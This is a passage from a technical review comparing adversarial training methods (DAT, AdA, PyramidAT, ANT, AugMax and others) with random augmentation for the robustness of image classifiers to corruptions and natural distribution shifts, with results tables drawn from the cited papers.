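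$$v_q=\arg\min_{z_k}\|v-z_k\|$$

Suppose the vectors were single numbers and the codebook contained only 0 and 1. A value of 0.45 becomes 0. If a small change to the pixels moves it to 0.49, it still becomes 0, and the decoder receives the same code. If the change moves it to 0.55, it becomes 1, and the decoder draws something else there. VQGAN thus either discards a pixel perturbation or converts it into a different piece of image from its codebook.

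Gradient methods have difficulty with the replacement step because it is flat except at 0.5, where it jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. The usual remedy is a straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient back unchanged, as if the step's output equalled its input. The gradient would still have to pass through the decoder and encoder, which Mao and colleagues estimate would more than triple the memory and computation of ordinary adversarial training.

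They therefore apply the same trick to VQGAN as a whole. A good VQGAN returns nearly the image it received, so the gradient at the output should be a reasonable substitute for the gradient at the input. Write Q(x) for the image that VQGAN returns. DAT computes

$$\hat{x}=Q(x),\qquad \delta=\alpha\,\nabla_{\hat{x}}L(\theta,\hat{x},y),\qquad x_a=Q(x+\delta)$$

with α = 0.1. The algorithm is short.

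1. Pass the training image through VQGAN.
2. Compute the classifier's loss on the result and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Multiply the gradient by α, and add it to the original image.
4. Pass this altered image through VQGAN, which changes some of the codes.
5. Update the classifier on the output.

DAT never changes VQGAN's weights and does not use VQGAN at test time. With α = 0.1, the perturbation alters 3.8% of the codes, or about 30 out of 784. Stronger perturbations do harm. When α is 0.4, 13% of the codes change and the mCE of a ResNet-50 rises from 74.16 to 77.25, which is slightly worse than with ordinary training.

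The pixel perturbation δ in DAT seems to be small in practice, even though DAT sets no limit on it. Leaving δ unlimited fits the idea that a generator makes large changes safe, but when Mao and colleagues limited it to 4 brightness levels per pixel, the mCE was 74.12, practically the same as without a limit. The decoder can turn a small perturbation into a larger change, but DAT's search itself stays close to the photograph.

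Mao and colleagues attribute DAT's success to the realism of its images. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images inside a pretrained network and is lower when the sets are more similar. DAT's images score 14.65, compared with 65.18 for ordinary adversarial examples. Their means and variances in the last normalisation layer of a ResNet-50 also correlate more strongly with those of clean images. If mismatched statistics lower clean accuracy, as the AdvProp paper argues, this closer match would explain why DAT does not need separate normalisation layers.

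Realism explains less well why accuracy improves on sketches, which are far from the training distribution. In the digit experiments with M-ADA, most of the advantage came from pushing images away from the training distribution. Realism may protect clean accuracy, while the gains on unfamiliar images may come from the altered codes.

### What DAT gains

The next table gives Mao and colleagues' results for three networks. Scores are percentage accuracies, except for ImageNet-C, where they are mCE and lower is better. The AdvProp and PyramidAT rows come from the same paper.

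| Network | Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketch | Stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.13 | 76.70 | 0.00 | 36.17 | 24.09 | 7.38 |
| ResNet-50 | AdvProp | 77.59 | 70.53 | 4.33 | 38.75 | 25.51 | 7.99 |
| ResNet-50 | DAT | 76.52 | 74.16 | 4.38 | 41.90 | 27.27 | 10.80 |
| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 79.91 | 54.50 | 19.03 | 39.46 | 29.16 | 16.62 |
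| ViT-B/16 | PyramidAT | 81.68 | 44.95 | 23.18 | 47.30 | 36.87 | 20.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | DAT | 81.46 | 44.65 | 30.15 | 47.34 | 34.77 | 23.13 |
| MAE ViT-Huge | Ordinary | 86.90 | 33.92 | 68.18 | 64.12 | 49.08 | 26.36 |
| MAE ViT-Huge | DAT | 87.02 | 31.40 | 68.92 | 65.61 | 50.03 | 32.77 |

DAT improves every score in the table over ordinary training, including clean accuracy. On ImageNet-C, it lowers mCE by 3% of its starting value for ResNet-50, 18% for ViT-B/16 and 7% for ViT-Huge.

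On ViT-B/16, DAT is nearly tied with PyramidAT, which needs no generator, on clean images, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. DAT is 7 points ahead on ImageNet-A and 3 points ahead on Stylized-ImageNet, while PyramidAT is 2 points ahead on sketches. A suitably structured search over pixels can therefore achieve most of DAT's gains on this network. DAT's practical advantage is that it needs half as much computation as AdvProp with five attack steps. It uses one step and takes 3.5 times as much computation as ordinary training.

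On ResNet-50, AdvProp does better than DAT on ImageNet-C and on clean images. DAT leads by 3 points on ImageNet-R in this comparison, but Mei and colleagues measured 42.3% for AdvProp on the same benchmark, which would erase the lead. ResNet-50's rise from zero on ImageNet-A is also weak evidence of robustness, because the benchmark consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Even a ResNet-50 trained with a tiny l2 radius of 0.01 scores 2.1%.

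Mao and colleagues also compared DAT with 14 released ResNet-50 models that other researchers had trained on norm-bounded perturbations. The best of these has an mCE of 75.33, again at an l2 radius of 0.01, which is only about a point worse than DAT's 74.16. The worst has an mCE of 91.59, at an l∞ radius of 8/255. One l∞ model beats DAT on Stylized-ImageNet, with 12.36%, but its clean accuracy is 69.10%. DAT is more accurate than the ordinary network on clean photographs, while all 14 models are less accurate. So for ResNet-50 the generator's main benefit is that it avoids the loss of clean accuracy.

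Fog and low contrast remain a problem for ResNet-50. DAT lowers its accuracy on both and, by smaller amounts, on motion blur and defocus blur. On ViT-B/16, DAT raises accuracy on all 15 corruptions, including from 60.2% to 71.7% at low contrast. The weakness therefore depends on both the network and the perturbation set.

With DAT, ViT-Huge scored 31.40 on ImageNet-C, beating the record of 41.42 that Herrmann and colleagues had set with PyramidAT. The network had been pretrained by masked autoencoding (MAE), in which it reconstructs hidden parts of images without using labels, and it already scored 33.92 without DAT. About three quarters of the improvement over PyramidAT's record therefore came from the larger, pretrained network rather than DAT. DAT's own contribution is much bigger on Stylized-ImageNet, at 6.4 points.

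DAT has smaller benefits outside ordinary classification. It raised the mean average precision of YOLOv3, an object detector, from 18.39 to 20.55 on corrupted images, with almost no change on clean ones. The PACS dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Networks trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth averaged 72.6% accuracy with DAT, compared with 69.9% and 72.2% with two earlier methods of adversarial augmentation.

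### Searching a generator's inputs

While AdA changes a generator's weights and DAT changes its codes, several other methods change its inputs, which often correspond to recognisable properties of a picture. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) used StyleGAN, a generator whose inputs control coarse properties such as pose separately from fine ones such as colour. The method first finds the inputs that reproduce a given photograph, then searches only over those that shouldn't affect the photograph's label.

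Finding these inputs takes a separate optimisation for every training image, which is impractical for large datasets. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, avoid this by starting from images generated by StyleGAN. They adjust StyleGAN's inputs until the classifier makes a mistake, discard any image that needs more than ten steps, and train on equal numbers of real and altered images.

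Searching an image generator for training pictures raised accuracy on ten kinds of scene from 88.9% to 89.5%. In a test of out-of-distribution accuracy, a network learned to tell cars from cats in one photograph collection and was tested on ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 91.4% to 92.0%. Both gains are small and might come partly from the additional generated pictures, since the comparison network had none.

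Poursaeed and colleagues checked whether the search preserves labels, which AdA's theory only assumes. They showed each of 4,800 altered pictures to three paid volunteers. The majority agreed with the intended label for 99.7% of the pictures with fine changes and 98.7% of those with coarse changes. Evidently, a generator can keep most labels intact when the search is short.

*Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, 2021) lets the user name the properties that may change. In one experiment, a network had to recognise the colour of a computer-drawn block, and the test pictures showed combinations of material and position that were absent from the training pictures. A generator called AttGAN redrew the blocks with different properties. Accuracy on the new combinations rose from 59.9% to 69.5%, compared with 65.5% for M-ADA.

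Unlike the usual inner maximisation, this search keeps the classification loss low, so that the block's colour doesn't change, while moving the picture's properties and features as far as possible from the original. When moving away had too much weight, AttGAN drew several blocks of different colours in one picture, and the label no longer made sense.

Gokhale and colleagues also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity from 66.4% to 72.3%. Instead of a learned generator, they used a hand-written function that adds blur and noise. Blur and noise are two of the benchmark's four families of corruption, so improvement on those is unsurprising. Accuracy on weather effects, which the function doesn't imitate, also rose, from 70.6% to 77.8%.

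### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, have since overtaken generators like StyleGAN in realism. Wu and colleagues used them to generate extra training images. Recent work also uses them to find adversarial examples or defend against them.

*NatADiff* (2025) uses a classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model towards pictures that fool the classifier. In one example, the goal is a picture of a tiger that a ResNet-50 labels "toilet paper". The method evaluates the classifier on randomly altered copies of the picture, which weakens the fine pixel patterns that normally fool networks and encourages visible features of the wrong class instead. The paper measures how often the pictures fool classifiers and how realistic they look, but not whether training on them would improve accuracy on other data. The visible features could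 also cause trouble in training, because a tiger that looks partly like toilet paper is a realistic example to learn from only if people still see a tiger.

*Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (2025) also uses diffusion to generate difficult images while constraining what they may look like.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model as a teacher instead. Adversarial training then also encourages the classifier's internal signals to resemble the diffusion model's, which are already partly robust. This consistently improved adversarial training across several datasets. But the perturbations are still the usual ones, and greater resistance to attack doesn't guarantee greater accuracy on blurred photographs or sketches.

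### Does the generator bring in outside knowledge?

A generator trained on other images may pass on information that the ordinary network never had. Part of the gain would then come from the additional data, so a fair comparison would give the ordinary network the same data.

Mao and colleagues describe DAT's record as achieved "without extra data", but the VQGAN they used for their main results had been trained on OpenImages, a separate collection of photographs. They also tried other versions of VQGAN with ResNet-50, and those results allow a rough estimate of how much the outside photographs matter.

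| VQGAN's training images | Pixels per code | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DAT | – | 76.70 | 36.17 |
| OpenImages | 8 by 8 | 74.16 | 41.90 |
| OpenImages | 16 by 16 | 74.71 | 40.64 |
| ImageNet | 16 by 16 | 75.38 | 40.66 |

With a VQGAN trained only on ImageNet, DAT keeps about half of its gain on ImageNet-C and nearly four fifths of its gain on ImageNet-R. Part of the loss comes from this VQGAN's coarser codes. Of the two VQGANs with 16 by 16 blocks, the one trained on OpenImages gives a result 0.67 points better on ImageNet-C and the same result on ImageNet-R, though the comparison isn't exact because their codebook vectors differ in length. Outside data seems to help DAT somewhat on corruptions, but most of the improvement on renditions doesn't depend on it.

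Mao and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on VQGAN's reconstructions without any perturbation, which gave an mCE of 76.31 and an ImageNet-R accuracy of 38.41%. Reconstruction alone therefore produces about 15% of DAT's gain on ImageNet-C and 40% of its gain on ImageNet-R, and the rest comes from altering the codes.

AdA's best generator on CIFAR-10, EDSR, raises the same concern because Calian and colleagues used weights that others had trained. Their U-Net, which they trained on CIFAR-10 itself, lowered the error on corrupted images from 29.37% to 23.11%, so AdA can help without outside images. That is a little under half of EDSR's gain, but the two generators also differ in design and size, so the cause of EDSR's advantage is unclear. Training EDSR from scratch on CIFAR-10 would show how much of the advantage comes from its training data.

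The choice of generator can also introduce knowledge of the test corruptions. CAE and VQ-VAE compress images, and JPEG compression is one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Training with CAE lowers accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs by 18 points, yet it reduces the error on JPEG-compressed ones from 55.9% to 47.8%. VQ-VAE lowers clean accuracy by 15 points and reduces the JPEG error to 43.6%. Both networks probably leave artifacts similar to JPEG's, so their benefit on this corruption is not evidence of robustness to unforeseen corruptions.

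According to Calian and colleagues, Wong and Kolter went much further in this direction by training generators on some of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions themselves and then training classifiers on the output. Their classifiers reached an error of 9.5% to 9.7%, compared with 15.47% for AdA with EDSR. The classifiers may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests how much a generator can help when its designers know in advance which corruptions the test contains.

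## Does the worst case matter, or would random perturbations do as well?

Adversarial training makes the training images both more varied and harder for the current model. If the variety produces most of the gain, random changes should work about as well, without the need for a search. The cleanest test is to train two networks with the same perturbation set, using random perturbations for one and the worst ones found by search for the other.

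### Random pixels and random pyramids

Herrmann and colleagues ran this test on ViT-B/16, with both the pixel perturbations and PyramidAT's multi-scale tiles. They also trained all five networks, including the ordinary one, with RandAugment, which applies random edits such as rotations and colour changes. The scores are percentage accuracies, except for ImageNet-C, where they are mCE and lower is better.

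| Added perturbation | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.92 | 52.46 | 17.48 | 38.24 |
| Random pixel | 79.72 | 52.83 | 17.81 | 39.01 |
| Adversarial pixel | 80.42 | 47.68 | 19.15 | 45.39 |
| Random pyramid | 80.06 | 52.49 | 19.15 | 39.78 |
| Adversarial pyramid | 81.71 | 44.99 | 22.99 | 47.66 |

The adversarial pyramid lowers mCE on ImageNet-C by 7.5 points, while the random pyramid does not lower it. The random pyramid produces about 30% of the adversarial pyramid's gain on ImageNet-A and 16% of its gain on ImageNet-R. After fine-tuning on larger images, the random pyramid still produces less than a tenth of the adversarial pyramid's reduction in mCE. For these two perturbation sets, most of the benefit comes from searching for the worst case.

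### Why small random changes do so little

A rough calculation shows why the random versions are so weak. Suppose the loss is nearly linear close to an image. A change of l2 length r then raises the loss most if it points along the gradient. A random change of the same length spreads over all d pixel values, and its component along the gradient is typically only r/√d. Since √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a photograph 224 pixels wide, a small random change hardly moves the image along the gradient. The pyramid's coarsest scale has only 147 free values, so √d is about 12. A larger share of a random change therefore lies along the gradient there, which may be why random pyramids help slightly more than random pixels.

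By the same reasoning, a random change could match an adversarial one if it were much larger. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 has an l2 norm of about 5.5 and moves an image about as far along the gradient as an adversarial change with an l2 radius of 0.1. Kireev and colleagues tuned both methods on CIFAR-10-C, and the best settings were σ = 0.1 for noise added to half of the images and an l2 radius of 0.1 for adversarial training. They tried only five values of σ, so the exact match is partly luck.

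Herrmann and colleagues' control therefore shows that searching for the worst case matters within a given set of perturbations, but not that adversarial training beats a random method that can use larger ones.

### Gaussian noise and overfitting to one noise level

Kireev and colleagues' comparison gives random noise that freedom. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
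|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Gaussian noise on half of each batch | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
| l2 adversarial | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |

Adversarial training does better than training with noise added to every image, but worse than training with noise added to only half of the images, by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10-C and 6.8 points on ImageNet-100. In both cases, adversarial training keeps more accuracy on clean images.

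The large difference between the two noise schemes comes from overfitting to one noise level. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors with the same σ have almost the same length. With σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, that length is about 2.8, so a network that gets noise on every image trains only on images about 2.8 away from the originals. Kireev and colleagues measured such a network's loss on 1,000 test images as they varied the noise. The loss was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and rose in both directions, so the network did worse on cleaner images than on images with close to the training noise. On ImageNet-100, the problem was severe enough that the best σ they tried was the smallest, 0.001, and even that lowered accuracy on corrupted images.

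Leaving half of each batch clean largely fixes this on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100 the loss still has a bump, and is about 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.2 as at σ = 0.45. Adversarial training doesn't have this problem, and it works nearly as well with adversarial examples in the whole batch as in half of it. One reason may be that its perturbations are much smaller. Another is that a low worst-case loss over a ball guarantees a low loss everywhere inside it, but a low average loss at one distance doesn't guarantee a low loss at other distances.

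### How much of the noise result is overlap?

Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions, and shot and impulse noise resemble it. Kireev and colleagues therefore present the Gaussian results only to illustrate what training on the test corruptions can achieve.

On CIFAR-10-C the overlap could explain the whole lead. A lead of 8 points on each of the three noise types, and none on the other 12 corruptions, would average out to the observed 1.6 points. The l2-trained network makes enough mistakes on the noise types for an 8-point lead to be possible. In the breakdown by family, Gaussian augmentation also made the network less accurate than ordinary training on weather and digital corruptions.

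On ImageNet-100 the lead would require 34 extra points on each noise type. Rusak and colleagues found a similar gain on the full ImageNet, where training with Gaussian noise raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the noise corruptions from about 27% to 59%. These percentages are calculated from the model's accuracies with the noise types included and excluded.

But noise training also helped Rusak and colleagues' network on the other 12 corruptions, where accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Earlier studies had found little or no benefit. Rusak and colleagues attribute this to badly chosen noise levels, which were either so large that the network overfitted to them or too small to matter. They started from a pretrained network, added noise to only half of each batch, and found that σ = 0.5 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) worked best. The results of both noise training and adversarial training depend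 on the strength of the perturbations, so comparing a tuned version of one with an untuned version of the other is a poor test of whether searching for the worst case helps.

### Learned noise

Rusak and colleagues also built an adversarial version of noise training, called adversarial noise training (ANT). A small generator network turns Gaussian noise into noise with a different distribution, and the method rescales the result to a fixed l2 length. The generator processes each pixel position separately, so it can't produce spatial patterns. Because the generator doesn't take the image as input, ANT searches for the kind of noise that raises the average loss most, not for the worst change to a particular image.

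Training alternates between the classifier and the generator. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier versions of it, so that the classifier doesn't forget the earlier noise. A new generator periodically starts from scratch. A second version, ANT 3×3, lets neighbouring pixels influence each other, which can produce flecks that look like snow.

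These are ResNet-50 accuracies in per cent.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Speckle noise | 75.8 | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| ANT | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| ANT 3×3 | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |

ANT beats training with Gaussian noise by 1.7 points overall but by only 0.6 on the corruptions that aren't noise, where Gaussian noise achieves almost nine tenths of ANT's gain. ANT 3×3 does better on snow than the simpler version, but its average on the non-noise corruptions is no better than Gaussian noise's. On MNIST-C, Gaussian noise and ANT scored about the same.

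Two further experiments suggest that variety is the useful part of ANT. Without the noise from earlier generators, its accuracy fell to 48.9%, slightly below that of plain Gaussian noise. When the classifier trained on noise sampled at random from the learned distributions, its accuracy stayed at 51.1% overall and fell by only 0.4 points without the noise types. Once ANT has found a good collection of noises, it may not need to keep searching for the worst noise for the current classifier.

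Searching for worst-case noise helps a lot against the kind of noise it was designed for. Rusak and colleagues measured how long a noise vector must be to change the network's answer on a typical test image. For noise from a newly trained adversarial generator, the length was 15.7 for the ordinary network, 31.8 after Gaussian training and 95.4 after adversarial noise training (ANT). ANT's threefold advantage over Gaussian training nearly disappears on blur, weather and digital corruptions.

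### AugMix and DeepAugment

On the corruptions other than noise, the most accurate network in the table trained with AugMix, which involves no search. AugMix sends an image through three chains by default, each with one to three randomly chosen edits such as rotating, shearing or posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels. It then blends the results with each other and with the original:

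$$x'=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x)$$

Here c₁ to c₃ are the chains, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and m is the share of the original image. AugMix draws the chains, the weights and m at random. If the chains turn a pixel value of 100 into 60, 120 and 180, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an average of 102, and with m = 0.4 the final value is 101.2. Blending keeps the image recognisable even when one chain damages it badly.

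AugMix leaves out edits that match the benchmark's corruptions, such as changes in contrast and brightness. Some overlap remains, because, as Rusak and colleagues point out, a posterised image looks much like a JPEG-compressed one. Kireev and colleagues cite work suggesting that the most effective augmentations are those that look most like the test corruptions. Random methods therefore benefit from overlap even when their developers try to avoid it, and a method that searches through pixels has less opportunity to benefit in this way.

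DeepAugment distorts two networks, EDSR and CAE, using hand-written rules that include setting weights to zero, flipping their signs and transposing them. The rules cover nine kinds of operation for CAE and 17 for EDSR. DeepAugment also scrambles the networks' internal signals. Each image needs one pass through a distorted network, which can be done before training starts.

### What AdversarialAugment adds to random methods

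Calian and colleagues tested AdA, which searches for harmful changes to a generator's weights, both alone and combined with the two random methods, DeepAugment and AugMix. In the combination, DeepAugment distorts the image first, AdA searches for a further distortion, and AugMix is applied last. The CIFAR-10-C figures are error rates in per cent and the ImageNet-C figures are mCE, so lower is better for both.

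| Random augmentation | CIFAR-10-C, no AdA | CIFAR-10-C, AdA with EDSR | ImageNet-C, no AdA | ImageNet-C, AdA with all four generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.37 | 15.47 | 82.40 | 75.03 |
| AugMix | 12.26 | 9.40 | 77.12 | 72.27 |
| DeepAugment | 11.94 | 12.37 | 73.04 | 65.54 |
| Both | 7.99 | 7.83 | 70.05 | 62.90 |

On CIFAR-10-C, AdA alone does worse than either random method. Adding it improves AugMix by nearly three points but makes DeepAugment slightly worse, perhaps because AdA and DeepAugment distort images in similar ways. Adding AdA to both random methods together lowers the error from 7.99% to 7.83%. This was a record, but the difference is too small to show that the search helps. Calian and colleagues' appendix lists a classifier trained with AdA and AugMix whose error is 8.80%, compared with 9.40% in the main results. If these are two runs of the same method, chance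 alone can change the error by more than that 0.16-point improvement.

AdA helps far more on ImageNet-C, where it improves the combination of both random methods by 7.15 points. Some of this gain could come from added variety, because AdA also uses two generators that DeepAugment lacks. But there is fairly good evidence that the search itself helps, because with EDSR alone, which DeepAugment already uses, AdA still achieves about four fifths of the full improvement (an mCE of 64.31), and clean accuracy rises slightly, from 71.57% to 72.03%.

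However, nearly four fifths of the total reduction in error comes from digital corruptions, where the average error falls from 59.1% to 44.3%. The error on weather corruptions doesn't improve. As with AdA alone, training on shrunken photographs may have inflated the gain.

Comparing AdA with DeepAugment doesn't isolate the effect of the search either, because DeepAugment can flip the sign of a weight or set it to zero, which AdA's small radius rules out. Training on AdA's random starting points, without any search steps, would be the counterpart of Herrmann and colleagues' random pyramid.

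### Choosing ordinary edits adversarially

Several methods apply the worst-case idea to rotations, colour changes and other ordinary edits. The simplest is *MaxUp* (2020), which makes several random versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. If three versions have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4, ordinary augmentation minimises their average, 0.7, while MaxUp minimises 1.4. Training becomes more adversarial as the number of versions grows, from ordinary random augmentation with one version to something approaching a full search with very many. *MaxUp* aims mainly at clean accuracy and reports substantial improvements over the random methods it builds on.

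*Adversarial AutoAugment* (2019) trains a second network to propose combinations of edits that raise the classifier's loss. Its reported gains in clean accuracy over a simple baseline are 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.4 and 1.7 for RandAugment. These results would favor the worst case if the proposed edits were the worst ones, which Blaas, Suau and colleagues doubted in *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (2021). They replaced the second network with an exhaustive search. After each pass through the data, they measured the average loss under every available combination of edits and trained on the one with the highest loss.

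The exact search lowered clean accuracy by about a point compared with the baseline, while random edits raised it by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. The exact search picked rotation, inversion or brightness more than half of the time, and it used the strongest settings 77% of the time. Adversarial AutoAugment used the strongest settings less than 30% of the time and chose almost evenly among the edits. Blaas and colleagues conclude that Adversarial AutoAugment succeeded because its noisy search made its edits close to random.

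This result is compatible with the one for PyramidAT. The exhaustive search chose one combination for the whole dataset, which removed almost all variety, whereas PyramidAT finds a different change for each image and also trains on an unperturbed copy. When Blaas and colleagues paired each hard edit with an easy one, the gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.8 points, the same as with two random edits. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.9 points, half the gain from random edits. Their experiments measured only clean accuracy, so they are indirect evidence about accuracy on corrupted images and sketches.

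*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) picks AugMix's edits at random, which keeps their variety, then searches only for the blending weights and the share of the original image that raise the loss most. With three chains, the search covers just three free numbers. The full method beats the previous best results by 3.03 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.71 on ImageNet-C, but it also includes a new normalisation layer, which normalises half of the signals separately for each image. Without that layer, Wang and colleagues found only a marginal improvement over AugMix. The earlier calculation would predict a small benefit, because random weights will often be close to the worst choice when there are only three numbers to choose.

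*AdvST* (2023) searches over the settings of the edits, such as the angle of a rotation, and links this to distributionally robust optimisation. It had the best average result on three benchmarks for training on one source and testing on others. This result can be credited to the search only if the same edits do worse with random settings.

### When does the search repay its cost?

Random perturbations take almost no computation, so a fair comparison would give the random and adversarial methods the same total amount. Extra computation can improve accuracy by itself. When Blaas and colleagues used two randomly edited copies of each batch instead of one, the gain in clean accuracy grew from 0.5 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and from 1.3 to 1.8 on CIFAR-100. Adversarial AutoAugment also trains on several copies of each batch, so part of its lead over RandAugment may come from the additional copies.

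PyramidAT with five attack steps takes about seven times as much computation as ordinary training, while a random pyramid takes about twice as much. Herrmann and colleagues' ordinary network didn't improve with longer training, and the random pyramid left mCE unchanged, so training longer with either is unlikely to close a gap of 7.5 points. Searching for the worst case seems worth the extra computation here, at least for someone who wants better accuracy from a network of fixed size.

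Norm-bounded training takes much less compute, because one gradient step is enough at small radii. On ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues' adversarial training took 5.8 hours, compared with 3.9 for ordinary training. If the expected corruption is sensor noise, adding random noise to half of the images is still the better choice, since it is faster and more accurate. If the type of corruption is unknown, adversarial training has the advantage that it isn't tuned to one type, but it gains less than a point on ImageNet-100.

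On ImageNet, AugMax takes about 1.5 times as long to train as AugMix, which is a lot for a 0.71-point improvement. AdA's three search steps on ImageNet require about four times the usual computation in the classifier, plus the passes through the generator, and lower the mCE of the best random combination by 7 points. That computation could instead go toward a larger network. At full resolution, AugMix and DeepAugment together give a ResNet-50 an mCE of 53.6, and Calian and colleagues note that the much larger ResNeXt-101 reaches 44.5 with the same random methods. That is a bigger improvement than AdA's, but the larger network also needs more computation every time someone uses it, while AdA adds computation only during training.

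## Do the gains extend to natural shifts and misleading correlations?

The comparisons between adversarial and random training rely mostly on artificially corrupted images. Adversarial training has a much weaker record on natural shifts, which are differences in how people made or collected real images, such as an unusual viewpoint or a new selection of photographs. If the shift breaks a misleading correlation, for instance by showing cows on a beach instead of on grass, some forms of adversarial training make a model worse.

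### Effective robustness

Higher accuracy on a shifted test set, like a lower mCE, may only mean that the model is a better classifier in general rather than more robust to the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two effects with a measure called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

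Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the acc₂ expected of an ordinary model with the same acc₁. To find β, Taori and colleagues convert ordinary models' accuracies to log odds and fit a straight line through them.

Suppose a shift halves an ordinary model's odds of a correct answer. A model with 80% clean accuracy would go from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy, and one with 90% would go from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. The accuracies of the two models below come from an example by Taori and colleagues, but the halved odds are invented.

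| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Predicted by β (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 66.7 | +8.3 |
| B | 90 | 76 | 81.8 | −5.8 |

Model A loses much less accuracy under the shift than its clean accuracy would predict, but that doesn't make it the better choice, because model B is still more accurate on the shifted images. If A were B retrained with a new method, the method would have lowered shifted accuracy by one point. Taori and colleagues call this change relative robustness, and they count a method as useful only if both this change and the gain over predicted accuracy are positive.

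### Tests on natural shifts

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The collection includes 78 ordinary models, 86 that use a method for improving robustness, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation, and 30 trained on far more data. For the ordinary models, a line predicting shifted accuracy from clean accuracy explained practically all of the variation on ImageNet-V2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet.

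Most methods for improving robustness left models close to this line. Among the models that weren't ordinary, effective robustness on corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For robustness to pixel attacks, the correlation was −0.05. A model's resistance to noise or attacks is therefore a very weak predictor of how well it will do on a new set of ordinary photographs.

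Training on more data was the main exception, but the gains were small and uneven. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on such shifts, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.23 points.

Adversarially trained models did better on video. Taori and colleagues scored each model on the worst frame among the neighbours of a chosen frame. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same to a person, so this is about the closest natural counterpart to a small perturbation set. Models trained against norm-bounded perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But they started from lower accuracy, and adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary ones, by 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 on the second.

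ImageNet-A needs a different baseline because its makers selected photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while above that level each extra point of clean accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's clean accuracy by 0.7 points and its ImageNet-A accuracy by 7.0. On that trend, a 0.7-point rise in clean accuracy would bring at least 5.6 points on ImageNet-A, so it may explain most of the gain. This estimate is rough because Taori and colleagues measured clean accuracy only on the 200 classes in ImageNet-A.

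The same kind of estimate is a little more favourable to PyramidAT, which Herrmann and colleagues developed after these tests. It raised ViT-B/16's accuracy by 3.3 points on ImageNet-V2, 3.6 on ObjectNet and 1.8 on clean images. If the odds on the shifted sets had risen in proportion to the clean odds, the gains there would have been about 2.5 and 2.4 points. That leaves roughly 1 point of effective robustness on each shifted set.

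### Real blur and renditions

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected naturally blurry photographs and found that methods that help with ImageNet-C's artificial blur also help with real blur. DeepAugment, which they introduced in the same paper, also improved accuracy on the paintings and cartoons in ImageNet-R.

Taori and colleagues confirm the result for renditions. On ImageNet-R, effective robustness was 11.2 points for DeepAugment combined with AugMix and 7.5 points for an AdvProp model, which had the highest accuracy of any model without extra data, at 57.8%. A network trained with PGD, which also had layers that smooth its internal signals, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate on renditions than its ordinary counterpart. Norm-bounded training can therefore help on some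 natural shifts.

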